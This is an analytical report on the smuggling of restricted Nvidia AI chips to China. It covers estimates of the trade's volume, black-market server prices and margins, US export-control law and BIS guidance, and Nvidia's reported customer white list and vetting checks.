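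Posing as a neocloud is an effective disguise because real neoclouds also order far more hardware than their past revenue would justify, and may not have signed up all their tenants when they buy. A reseller would have to tell its supplier who the next buyer was, but a company that claims to be the end user, or to lease out machines that it keeps, gives the supplier no next buyer to check.

Nvidia relies on server makers for much of what it knows about later buyers, and in the Supermicro and Aperia cases the server makers were allegedly lied to. Asking Supermicro about Company-1 might not have helped, because a Supermicro co-founder and a manager in Taiwan were among those accused of arranging the fraud, and the paperwork on file was allegedly false.

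The size of the orders was harder to disguise. If Company-1's servers cost $400,000 each and drew 10 to 14 kilowatts, which is realistic for machines with eight of Nvidia's recent chips, $2.5 billion would have bought a little over 6,000 of them. Running them all would take roughly 60 to 90 megawatts before cooling. That requires a large data centre or several smaller ones, and a supplier could ask for their addresses and electricity contracts. Supermicro was in the best position to ask. Nvidia could have asked too if it knew how much Company-1 was buying, but there is no public evidence on whether it did.

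Nvidia had more information about Megaspeed. It evidently knew the company by name and, if Megaspeed's website is accurate, had accepted it as a partner. When the large purchases began, public records already showed that Megaspeed had changed its name in 2023 and had a new owner. Swiftdata dates only from October 2023, the month before US rules began to require a licence for sales to companies with a Chinese ultimate parent. The timing may be a coincidence, but Singaporean registration does not establish who ultimately controlled either company, and that was a good reason to find out before selling billions of dollars' worth of chips.

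None of this proves that Nvidia knew of any diversion when it made a sale, and Huang has told Congress he believes it never did. The evidence suggests that Nvidia could have asked harder questions about Megaspeed in 2024 than about Company-1, whose name it may never have seen. The 2025 "no sell" list was also limited by what was known about buyers, because Nvidia could add a company only after somebody had become suspicious of it. A white list instead requires an unknown buyer to prove itself before it gets any chips.

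## How many chips were reaching China, and why did smuggling pay?

The criminal cases include sums for a few alleged schemes, but not for the whole trade. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most thorough attempt at a total. It estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Investigators who count only what they can find in public records get far smaller numbers.

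Smuggling was profitable because servers sold for far more in China than in the US. By April 2026 Chinese buyers were paying nearly twice the US price, although the premium had been quite small a few months earlier.

### What public records show

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, reported on 9 September 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China through three pathways. It traced the pathways using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data (C4ADS, 2026).

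The first runs through universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet on the same contracts, reports that the chips were often buried in large orders for many products. The sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia's products. One state-owned institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for a communications management platform.

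These contracts show that restricted chips were on sale in China, but not when the chips got there. The United States has restricted the A100 since October 2022, so a reseller could have delivered one in 2025 that had entered China legally before the restriction. Some of the documents are only invitations to bid. Shanghai Maritime University, for example, wanted ten gaming cards and two A800s, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under the first US rules, but had not yet awarded the contract.

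For the second pathway, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the price of one server with eight Blackwell chips. The analysts counted only chips that the records named, so they would have missed any declared to customs as "computer parts".

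The third pathway is opaque corporate ownership, for which C4ADS uses the example of Megaspeed. Its $4.6 billion figure is the value of all the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed reportedly imported from 2022 to 2025, not an estimate of smuggling. Adding it to the other two figures, which total about $15 million, would therefore be misleading.

C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an undercount, and they must be, because the servers that the Supermicro defendants allegedly sent to China in the spring of 2025 were worth more than 30 times as much as the chips it counted. Procurement records are better for identifying buyers than for measuring the trade. In 2024 C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 of them for a New York Times investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. Private internet companies, which probably want far more chips than a maritime university does, don't have to publish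 such records.

### Estimates of the whole trade

The best-known figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had been smuggled into China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that April. *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (Singh, 2025), a Reuters report, says the newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Reuters could not verify the finding. Epoch AI converts the sum into about 24,000 chips, a little over half of them B200s.

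Epoch AI's own total combines two estimates, one of chips leaving the legal supply chain and one of chips on sale inside China. Epoch AI expresses both in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. A B200 counts as about two and a half H100s.

The first estimate starts from public allegations made in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000). Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case went to China. For Megaspeed, it used the gap between the 136,000 chips the company had reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 Nvidia had catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 might have gone to China.

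A rough version of the calculation shows how the total comes about:

1. The midpoints of those two ranges, plus the smaller cases, give about 190,000 H100 equivalents.
2. Epoch AI expects about 80% of such reporting to be accurate, which leaves about 150,000.
3. It guesses that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 600,000.

Epoch AI's simulation, which draws thousands of values from each range, gives a median of 530,000. The third step, the detection rate, affects the result most. A rate of 80% would give a rough total of 190,000, and a rate of 10% would give 1.5 million. Nobody has measured the rate, so Epoch AI drew on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the top of its range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

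The list of allegations has weaknesses too. Its rough total of 600,000 chips falls to about 430,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. Epoch AI lists the servers in Singapore's $390 million fraud case as about 15,600 H100s, although the authorities there have not said which chips the servers contained.

The second estimate uses a method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024 but spoken to only a minority of them. For that year, Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The middle of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI then added an allowance for chips that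 buyers import without a vendor, which brought the estimate to roughly 145,000.

A vendor may exaggerate its sales to impress a customer, and two vendors may both count a chip that one sold to the other. But the method works even if no prosecutor or journalist has discovered how the chips left Singapore or Taiwan, so it is a useful check on the first estimate. Over both years, it gives a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both estimates depend heavily on investigative reporting and probably count some of the same chips.

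Two earlier estimates, from CNAS and from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, are similar. The brackets show the 90% ranges Epoch AI gives.

| Estimate | Year covered | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
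| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but more than 50% higher in computing power, because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips were Blackwells. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not independent.

All the estimates stop at the end of 2025, half a year before the reported cut to Nvidia's customer list. Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. No comparable estimate covers the months when Nvidia was reviewing its customers.

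### Why the figures are so far apart

A count of 56 chips and an estimate of several hundred thousand can both be correct because they measure different things. Some of the smallest numbers come from seizures. In May, Fortune (2026) described a case in which the US government was seeking the forfeiture of 50 H200s. Officials can seize only the chips still within their reach, and in the Supermicro case the servers had allegedly left for China before anyone inspected the warehouse.

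Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. But Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, and customs totals don't show which servers stayed in them.

The Financial Times's figure of $1 billion over three months would be $4 billion over a year. Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 chips for 2025 would be worth nearly $12 billion at the same average price per chip. The newspaper reported a minimum that it could support with documents and interviews, whereas Epoch AI also tried to include sales that nobody had found.

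An order-of-magnitude estimate is probably enough to judge Nvidia's customer list. Unless the main allegations are badly wrong, smugglers moved at least tens of thousands of chips a year. That is too many to carry in suitcases, so the trade needed buyers who could order whole servers in bulk.

### What a server cost in China

Prices are better documented than volumes, though they also come from unnamed traders. The usual benchmark is a server with eight B300 chips.

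| When | Price in China | US price quoted | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan ($585,000) | about $500,000 | about 17% |
| April 2026 | about 7 million yuan ($1.02 million) | about $550,000 | about 86% |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | about $400,000 | about 175% |

The first two rows come from *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026), a Reuters report of 30 April that cited four industry sources. The dollar prices for China in those rows use the report's exchange rate. The third row comes from a Financial Times report that OODA Loop excerpted. The Financial Times's US price is well below Reuters's, perhaps because the machines had different configurations or because large buyers get discounts. With Reuters's US price, the June premium would be about 100%.

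Pan and colleagues were the first to report a price of $1 million. Their article is probably the origin of the figure that The Next Web repeated in July, when it wrote that B300 servers sold for close to double the US list price.

The $2.8 million figure is harder to trace. On 7 November 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) referred to a "$2.8 million chip markup". Two days later, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave $2.8 million as the black-market price of a B300 "rack". The two articles appeared on sister websites and cover the same news, so they probably share a source, but that source is unclear. Downing's version is more plausible, because a $2.8 million markup would be absurd on a single chip and would bring the price of a $550,000 server to about $3.35 million.

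Even as a price, the $2.8 million figure is ambiguous because "rack" has no fixed size. Some traders use the word for a single eight-chip server, in which case the price had risen about two and a half times since June. If the rack held two such servers, each would cost $1.4 million, a much smaller rise. The figure is unlikely to refer to Nvidia's 72-chip rack, since that many chips would cost about $5 million at the US price of the smaller server. The $1 million and $2.8 million figures therefore need not conflict, but the price rise between June and November can't be calculated without knowing how many chips the rack held.

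Reuters's sources attributed the rise in the spring to strong demand from Chinese technology companies and to the March prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder, which frightened suppliers. Uncertainty over the H200 also pushed buyers towards the black market. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports, citing the Financial Times, that servers with the A100, by then five years old, had roughly tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000). Some companies were also modifying gaming cards to run AI models.

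Prices had already doubled before anyone reported the white list. Nvidia's stricter checks may have contributed if they began in the spring, as the Financial Times's sources suggested, but none of the traders mentioned them when explaining the increase.

### The margin on 100 servers

At the April prices, 100 B300 servers cost $55 million in the United States and sold for about $102 million in China. The gross margin was about $47 million, or 86% of the purchase cost. In late 2025, the same shipment would have cost $50 million and sold for about $58.5 million, a margin of $8.5 million. The June prices give a margin of $55 million to $70 million, depending on which US price is right.

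The Chinese price is what the final buyer pays. Several intermediaries share the margin, which must also cover the false paperwork and the financing for the purchase, so the person who takes the legal risk may receive only a small part of it.

The margin also determines how many servers a smuggling ring can lose and still break even. At late 2025 prices, it would have covered its purchase cost if no more than 14 of the 100 servers were seized. In April it could have lost 46. Enforcement that makes chips scarce therefore also raises the reward for anyone still able to supply them, especially a supplier who has already got past the checks. The extra money can't offset the risk of prison, which may be why the Supermicro arrests seem to have reduced supply more than seizures had.

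The black market seems to have been well supplied in late 2025, when the premium was only 17%. Buyers would have bid up the price if chips had been very hard to get. Ample supply also fits the large volumes that Epoch AI estimated for that year. The 17% premium may not have been typical, though. In July 2025, servers with eight B200s sold for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, a 50% markup, according to the technology publication DIGITIMES.

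Selling these chips inside China is not illegal, according to Epoch AI, so the legal risk falls mostly on the part of the trade outside the country. Vendors advertised them openly on TikTok and the social network RedNote. But Pan and colleagues reported that many large Chinese companies avoided keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions, and that some companies put off by the price looked into renting. Rents had reached 190,000 yuan a month on one-year contracts. If that was the rent for one server, an owner who had paid 7 million yuan would need about 37 months to recover the price, not counting electricity.

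### Whether smuggled servers are a dead end

In July 2025 Nvidia told Reuters that building data centres with smuggled products was technically and financially inefficient because the company services and supports only authorised products, Singh reported. In April 2026 it called diversion "a recipe for failure" as systems become larger and more complex. Huang has described smuggled data centres as a dead end for the same reason.

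The argument has some force, because AI servers break down and their owners need spare parts, software updates and engineers who can find faults in the connections between machines. A buyer without a warranty must find these elsewhere or write off a million-dollar server when it fails.

But Chinese buyers could find at least some of it elsewhere. DIGITIMES reported that vendors were offering testing and after-sales support with their B200 servers in 2025. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the hardware reviewers at Gamers Nexus visited independent repair shops in China that salvaged parts from dead boards of banned chips and modified them by hand. Such shops can keep individual boards working, but this does not show that they could maintain a cluster of thousands of chips.

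The prices are stronger evidence against Nvidia's argument. Traders and data centre operators presumably know that a smuggled server has no warranty, and they still paid twice the US price. Someone who needs three years to recover the cost expects the machine to last about that long. The price of A100 servers also tripled, and few people would pay more for old, unsupported hardware if it soon became useless. Buyers in China could not get an authorised B300, so they had to compare a smuggled one with a rented server or a Chinese chip, not with an authorised server as Nvidia does.

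There is also evidence that Chinese companies train AI models on restricted chips, but it doesn't show that the chips were smuggled into China. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the news agency AFP that Chinese developers still trained on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. In both cases, the companies could have rented the chips from data centres in Malaysia or Thailand that might have Nvidia's full support.

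In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, had built a new model with thousands of chips that had been taken out of servers abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that it "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). DeepSeek did not respond. If the report is true, DeepSeek managed to run thousands of chips from dismantled servers without Nvidia's help.

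Nvidia's argument is probably stronger for its newest systems than for the servers that dominate the black market. An eight-chip server is a self-contained machine that a competent technician can install. A 72-chip rack needs liquid cooling and works as one unit, so it is harder to move unnoticed and harder to repair without the manufacturer. As customers switch to these racks, the lack of support may become a real obstacle to smuggling, but it did not stop buyers in the spring of 2026 from paying $1 million for a B300 server.

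## What did Washington demand, and what did the law require of Nvidia?

As the price of smuggled servers rose in the first half of 2026, members of Congress and Commerce Department officials publicly discussed Nvidia's chips reaching China. They wanted tighter licensing, technology to track chips, and answers from the company. None of them is known to have asked Nvidia for a list of approved customers in a public letter or hearing statement during those months, so the claim that Washington pushed Nvidia into making one still depends on the Financial Times's unnamed sources.

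US law required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned buyers and made a seller liable for ignoring signs that a buyer would divert the goods, but it did not require a list of approved customers.

### The pressure on record

On 29 January John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), he cited documents that the committee had obtained to argue that Nvidia had given DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, technical support for a model that the Chinese military later used. His complaint did not concern Nvidia's customers elsewhere in Asia.

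A House Foreign Affairs subcommittee held a hearing on chip smuggling on 24 February. Its chairman, Bill Huizenga, opened by citing a Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, according to the committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026). Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the hearing that the US was stepping up its efforts against smuggling, Bloomberg Law reported.

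The Supermicro charges of 19 March prompted two letters to Lutnick within four days. In one, posted on Senator Cotton's website, Cotton and Huizenga listed Megaspeed among several suspected cases of diversion and asked the department to require technical measures to prevent it. They had already proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are.

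Republican senator Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, went further in a letter on the committee's website (2026). They asked Lutnick to pause all active export licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China or to intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. The pause would last until officials had checked end users in person and Nvidia had strengthened its compliance programme.

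This would have missed most of the sales that worried officials. Vietnam was in a group of countries that needed licences, but ordinary buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand did not need them, so there were no licences to pause. To stop those sales, the government needed either a new rule or Nvidia's cooperation. That would have given officials a good reason to press the company in private, though no public document shows that they did.

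Nvidia answered that strict compliance was a top priority and that it worked closely with customers and the government, according to 3DTested's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*.

Warren also wrote to Nvidia on 1 June, and that letter comes closest to the subject of the white list. In the letter, posted on the Senate Banking Committee website, she asked whether the board's audit committee had reviewed Nvidia's customer checks since the Supermicro charges, and whether outside auditors had ever examined them. She also cited reports that chips had reached Alibaba through OBON, a company in Thailand. She invited Huang to testify on 11 June, and Nvidia had not commented on the invitation when Quartz (2026) reported it. As a member of the minority party, she could not compel him to come.

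One earlier report suggests that the US pressed Nvidia privately over customer checks. In February, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the US wanted to attach a "Know-Your-Customer" condition to licences for H200 sales in China, and that Nvidia had not accepted the wording, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). Those talks were about buyers in China, so they don't show that officials made similar demands about Singapore or Malaysia.

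### The guidance of 31 May

On Sunday 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a page of guidance on Chinese-owned buyers abroad, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. In June, BIS added in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that this also applied to products containing the chips, such as servers.

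BIS had introduced this requirement in November 2023, but later changes had left its status in doubt. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items*, by an international law firm, explains how:

1. The 2023 requirement depended on who owned the buyer, wherever the buyer was.
2. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for the most powerful chips in every country. The requirement for Chinese-owned buyers became part of this worldwide one.
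3. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters could not be sure whether it had also stopped enforcing the older requirement, which was now in the same section of the regulations.

BIS said in 2026 that the worldwide requirement had never stopped applying to buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the listed countries. Its decision not to enforce the requirement covered only other buyers.

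Suppose a group in Shenzhen owns a holding company in Singapore, which owns a data centre company in Malaysia. The Malaysian company wants to buy 100 AI servers with chips covered by the rule.

| When it orders | Does the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|
| After November 2023 | Yes, and BIS would presume denial |
| After the announcement of May 2025 | Yes, according to BIS's later guidance, but a seller could have read the announcement as meaning no |
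| After the guidance of 31 May 2026 | Yes, without any doubt about enforcement |

The holding company in Singapore makes no legal difference, but it makes the Shenzhen group harder to find. Malaysia's company register might show only a Singaporean shareholder, so the seller would have to look up that shareholder too. If the Shenzhen group owned only half of the holding company, even full records might not establish whether it was the "ultimate parent". BIS does not define the term, and Baker McKenzie notes that lawyers have wondered since 2023 whether a company can have more than one.

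If the Malaysian company had bought its servers in 2025, it could probably keep using them. BIS allowed "bona fide" data centre operators that otherwise followed the rules to keep and service their equipment until further notice, but it did not define "bona fide".

BIS said it had only clarified an existing rule, but Freifeld (2026), in *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, called the gap a potential loophole that the department itself had created. Hawkins, in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, reported that officials disagreed about what the policy had been. When Bloomberg asked whether BIS had issued "any other written communication" confirming the loophole, an official replied that the agency was reviewing its records. The word "other" suggests Bloomberg knew of at least one. In another letter on 17 July, posted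 on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Warren demanded copies of any such letters and opinions. An exporter would have a strong defence if BIS had told it in writing that it needed no licence.

One industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips might have gone to Chinese-owned companies abroad during the year of uncertainty, according to Aaj TV's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). That would be on the same scale as Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in 2025. But this is one person's estimate, and the report does not explain its basis.

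An Nvidia official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already told it by letter to get licences for such sales. Reuters did not identify the letter, but it may have been the April 2025 order that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales. According to Nvidia's report for the quarter to 26 July (Nvidia, 2026), that order also covered any other chip with at least the H20's memory bandwidth, and it applied to sales to companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese. The B200 and B300 both meet that bandwidth threshold.

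An order of this kind binds only the company that receives it. A server maker that had not received one could have bought B200s from Nvidia and sold them to the Shenzhen group's Malaysian company, believing the sale was legal. Nvidia may therefore be right about its own sales even if Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, is right that Chinese companies were "very likely" buying Blackwell chips abroad in large numbers.

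Nvidia also said the guidance confirmed that its "sales and vetting process is correct", according to Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*. That is consistent with the customer cut reported six weeks later if Nvidia was by then applying a stricter standard than the law required.

### When a seller is liable

A company can break US export law without knowing it. If Nvidia shipped chips directly to the Malaysian company in the example without a licence, BIS could fine Nvidia even if Nvidia had never heard of the Shenzhen group. Nvidia warns investors that it may face penalties for violations that occur "without our knowledge".

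Nvidia's knowledge matters more when someone else diverts the goods. Suppose Nvidia lawfully sells chips to a server maker, which sells servers containing them to a neocloud in Singapore, and the neocloud secretly sends the servers to China. Nvidia would not be liable just because it made the chips, but it could be if it sold them knowing that a violation was about to occur, or if it helped bring one about.

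The regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. The authorities can infer this awareness when a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. Nvidia could therefore be found to have known that the neocloud was a front if it had strong enough reason to think so and shipped anyway, even without proof.

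BIS calls the warning signs "red flags". Its standing advice to exporters gives examples such as:

- a customer that is reluctant to explain what the product is for;
- a customer with little or no business background;
- an order that does not fit the customer's business, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers;
- a customer that turns down routine installation or maintenance;
- a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

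A seller has to look into a red flag, though the flag alone does not make a sale illegal. If the seller finds no good explanation and ships anyway, BIS may treat the seller as having known about any violation. BIS also treats "self-blinding", or avoiding bad news, as a reason for a heavier penalty.

Megaspeed fits the description of a customer with little business background, but so do many honest neoclouds. Nvidia's liability would therefore depend on what it asked Megaspeed and how Megaspeed answered, neither of which is public.

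The criminal cases also made it harder for Nvidia to claim it didn't know about chip diversion. In May 2025, Huang had told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Banks and Warren argued that press reports had already contradicted him. After March 2026, a large order from an unknown company in Southeast Asia looked much like the scheme prosecutors had described in the Supermicro case. Nvidia's lawyers would have had reason to recommend stricter checks even if Washington had not asked for them.

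*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For a sale of 100 B300 servers, worth a total of $55 million at April prices, the maximum would be $110 million. BIS sometimes imposes the maximum. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, which implies illegal sales of about $126 million.

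Peters told Congress that these penalties were too low, and compared them with the roughly $1.2 million that the government can impose for each illegal arms export. The comparison works only for small sales, since a fine of twice the value of a $55 million shipment would be $110 million. But he has a point about very large companies, because even that fine would be about 0.1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July.

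Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also bar a company from exporting. An export ban would hurt Nvidia far more than a fine, but it would also damage the American AI industry so much that the threat is hard to believe.

### Where the white list went beyond the law

The reported checks, the list itself and some related measures compare with Nvidia's legal duties in July 2026 roughly as follows.

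| Measure | Did the law require it? |
|---|---|
| Refusing a Chinese-owned buyer that has no licence | Yes |
| Investigating warning signs before a sale | Yes, in effect |
| Tracing a buyer's owners | It set no procedure, but a seller that missed a Chinese parent could be fined |
| Visiting data centres and reviewing contracts | Not for every customer, though either could help to explain a warning sign |
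| Interviewing a neocloud's tenants | Generally not, because Chinese companies could lawfully rent the chips |
| Refusing customers until they pass a review | No |

Nvidia could hardly follow the guidance without tracing who owns its customers, though this is not among the reported checks. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised exporters on its blog, CM Trade Law, to find out who ultimately owned their customers, wherever those customers operated.

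The white list may have departed furthest from the law in its treatment of tenants. In July, a Singaporean-owned neocloud with mostly Chinese tenants was normally a lawful customer unless, for example, the seller knew that a tenant would use the chips for weapons or military intelligence. If Nvidia rejected such neoclouds because they had ordinary Chinese tenants, it acted four months before the government required licences for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies. But it may instead have rejected them for hiding who their tenants were.

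No export rule obliges Nvidia to sell to anyone, so it was free to be stricter than the law, but it has not presented itself as being stricter. In the same quarterly report, published in August, Nvidia says any allegation that it complies with the letter but not the "spirit" of the rules is "incorrect".

### Should a company keep such a list?

The main argument for leaving the vetting to Nvidia is that the government could not do it well. The day after the Financial Times report, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. He wanted to increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669, and the number of officials stationed overseas, who cover every kind of controlled product, from 25 to 65.

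Nvidia can also act faster than BIS. It stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS added that company to the Entity List, and it can turn down an order based on a suspicion it could not prove in court. BIS promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and had not issued one when Warren wrote to Kessler in July 2026.

Nvidia's knowledge of its customers has limits, which weakens the argument based on it. The company can visit a data centre and knows how many chips a cluster of a given size needs. But it tells investors that it has no physical control of its products after a sale and must also rely on the compliance programmes of customers and partners. Smugglers allegedly used deception to get past some of those programmes.

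Nvidia has a conflict of interest because it earns money from the sales it is supposed to refuse. Banks and Warren wrote that BIS could no longer base licensing decisions on assurances from executives with "a financial stake in the outcome".

Nvidia might also be too harsh on some customers. It has agreed to buy computing capacity that certain neoclouds fail to sell, and it may receive a share of their revenue. When it vets other neoclouds, it may therefore be deciding whether its partners' competitors can get chips. There is no evidence that this conflict of interest influenced the white list, but outsiders could not detect such influence without seeing the names and the reasons.

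Government officials have conflicting aims too. The department that enforces the chip controls also promoted sales of the H200 to China, and the US government collects a 25% tariff on those chips. But BIS has to publish its rules and the names on its Entity List. A company on the list can ask to be removed, and an exporter can appeal if BIS refuses a licence. These rights are modest, but they are better than anything Nvidia is reported to offer. The Next Web pointed out that an honest operator in Malaysia or Singapore might be rejected because of a shareholder it could not easily explain, and would then have to reapply without knowing the criteria.

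Keeping the details of inspections private is reasonable, because a smuggler who knew exactly what inspectors looked for could stage it, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did in their warehouse. But that risk doesn't justify refusing to tell a rejected company whether the problem was its owners, its tenants or its paperwork.

The lack of an appeals process would be more serious if the Commerce Department did oversee the list, because officials could then influence who got chips without issuing a decision that anyone could challenge. It would be better for Nvidia to check customers and give each one it rejects its reasons, and for BIS to hear appeals. Even an overstretched agency could probably handle a few dozen appeals, if that is how many customers Nvidia turned away.

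## How did Nvidia check its customers, and what could the checks catch?

Nvidia sent staff to customers' data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users, according to the Financial Times's unnamed sources, as relayed by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia has since confirmed only that it makes checks at customer sites after shipment. Nobody has reported whether every customer went through all three checks, whether staff announced their visits, or what counted as a failure.

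These checks should stop a crude front company. They would be much less likely to catch a real data centre operator that sells a few servers on the side. They would also identify neoclouds that served Chinese companies legally, and in July 2026 Nvidia had to decide for itself how to treat them.

### What each step can establish

A visit before the sale can show that a data centre exists and has enough power and cooling. If an eight-chip server draws 10 to 14 kilowatts, as assumed earlier for the Supermicro case, 100 of them need 1 to 1.4 megawatts, not counting cooling, and an engineer can quickly tell whether a building has that much spare power. But the visit can't show whether the buyer will install the servers there.

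A visit after delivery can show that the servers arrived. Boxes in a warehouse are weak evidence, since the Supermicro defendants allegedly staged exactly that. Serial numbers on machines running tenants' work are much better evidence, but only for the day of the visit, because the operator could ship the machines out a week later.

It is unclear which contracts Nvidia verified. A data centre lease or an electricity contract would show that the buyer had somewhere to put the servers. Contracts with tenants would show who had agreed to pay for the servers, and Nvidia could compare the capacity rented with the number of chips ordered. A neocloud that orders 800 chips may be honest even if it has tenants for only 100, but the other 700 would have no confirmed use. Tenant contracts are easy to fake if the neocloud and its supposed tenant have the same owner.

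Interviews test whether a tenant exists and knows what it has rented. A company that trains AI models can explain what it is training, with which software and for how long, while a front company would need coaching to answer such questions. Interviews are also the best of the three steps for finding out who uses the chips. But the tenant might sublet its capacity, or leave after six months and be replaced by a tenant Nvidia has never spoken to.

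All three steps assess a company at one moment, but a place on the white list presumably covers its later orders too. A neocloud could follow the rules until it passed, then divert its next shipment. Repeating the checks often therefore matters about as much as making them strict, but there is no public information on how often Nvidia repeats them.

### What BIS had already advised

BIS had recommended much of this 14 months before the Financial Times report, in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The guidance lists 11 red flags for AI chips, in addition to BIS's standing ones, and seven checks that sellers should make on new customers and cloud providers.

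| What BIS advised in May 2025 | Nearest step reported in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Visit the data centre, or have an independent auditor confirm its statements | Staff visits |
| Get written confirmation that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers | Possibly the contract checks |
| Find out whether the order fits the customer's line of business | Interviews, and perhaps the contract checks |
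| Check the customer's date of incorporation, for instance whether it is after October 2022 | None |
| Trace the owners, to see whether the ultimate parent is in China or another listed country | None |
| Ask cloud providers to confirm that they do not give Chinese companies access to the chips for training AI models | None, though interviews could bring this out |

The newspaper's sources may not have thought the last three worth mentioning, since staff can look up owners and incorporation dates without leaving the office. But the blanket refusal of customers that had not passed the checks seems to be new in July.

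Some of the red flags can help a seller decide which customers to visit, but would be a poor basis for refusing them. One flag is that a customer received no advanced chips from abroad before October 2022. Another is that a customer did, but its imports have risen significantly since. Almost every growing company that rents out AI chips fits one of these two descriptions, whether or not it is honest.

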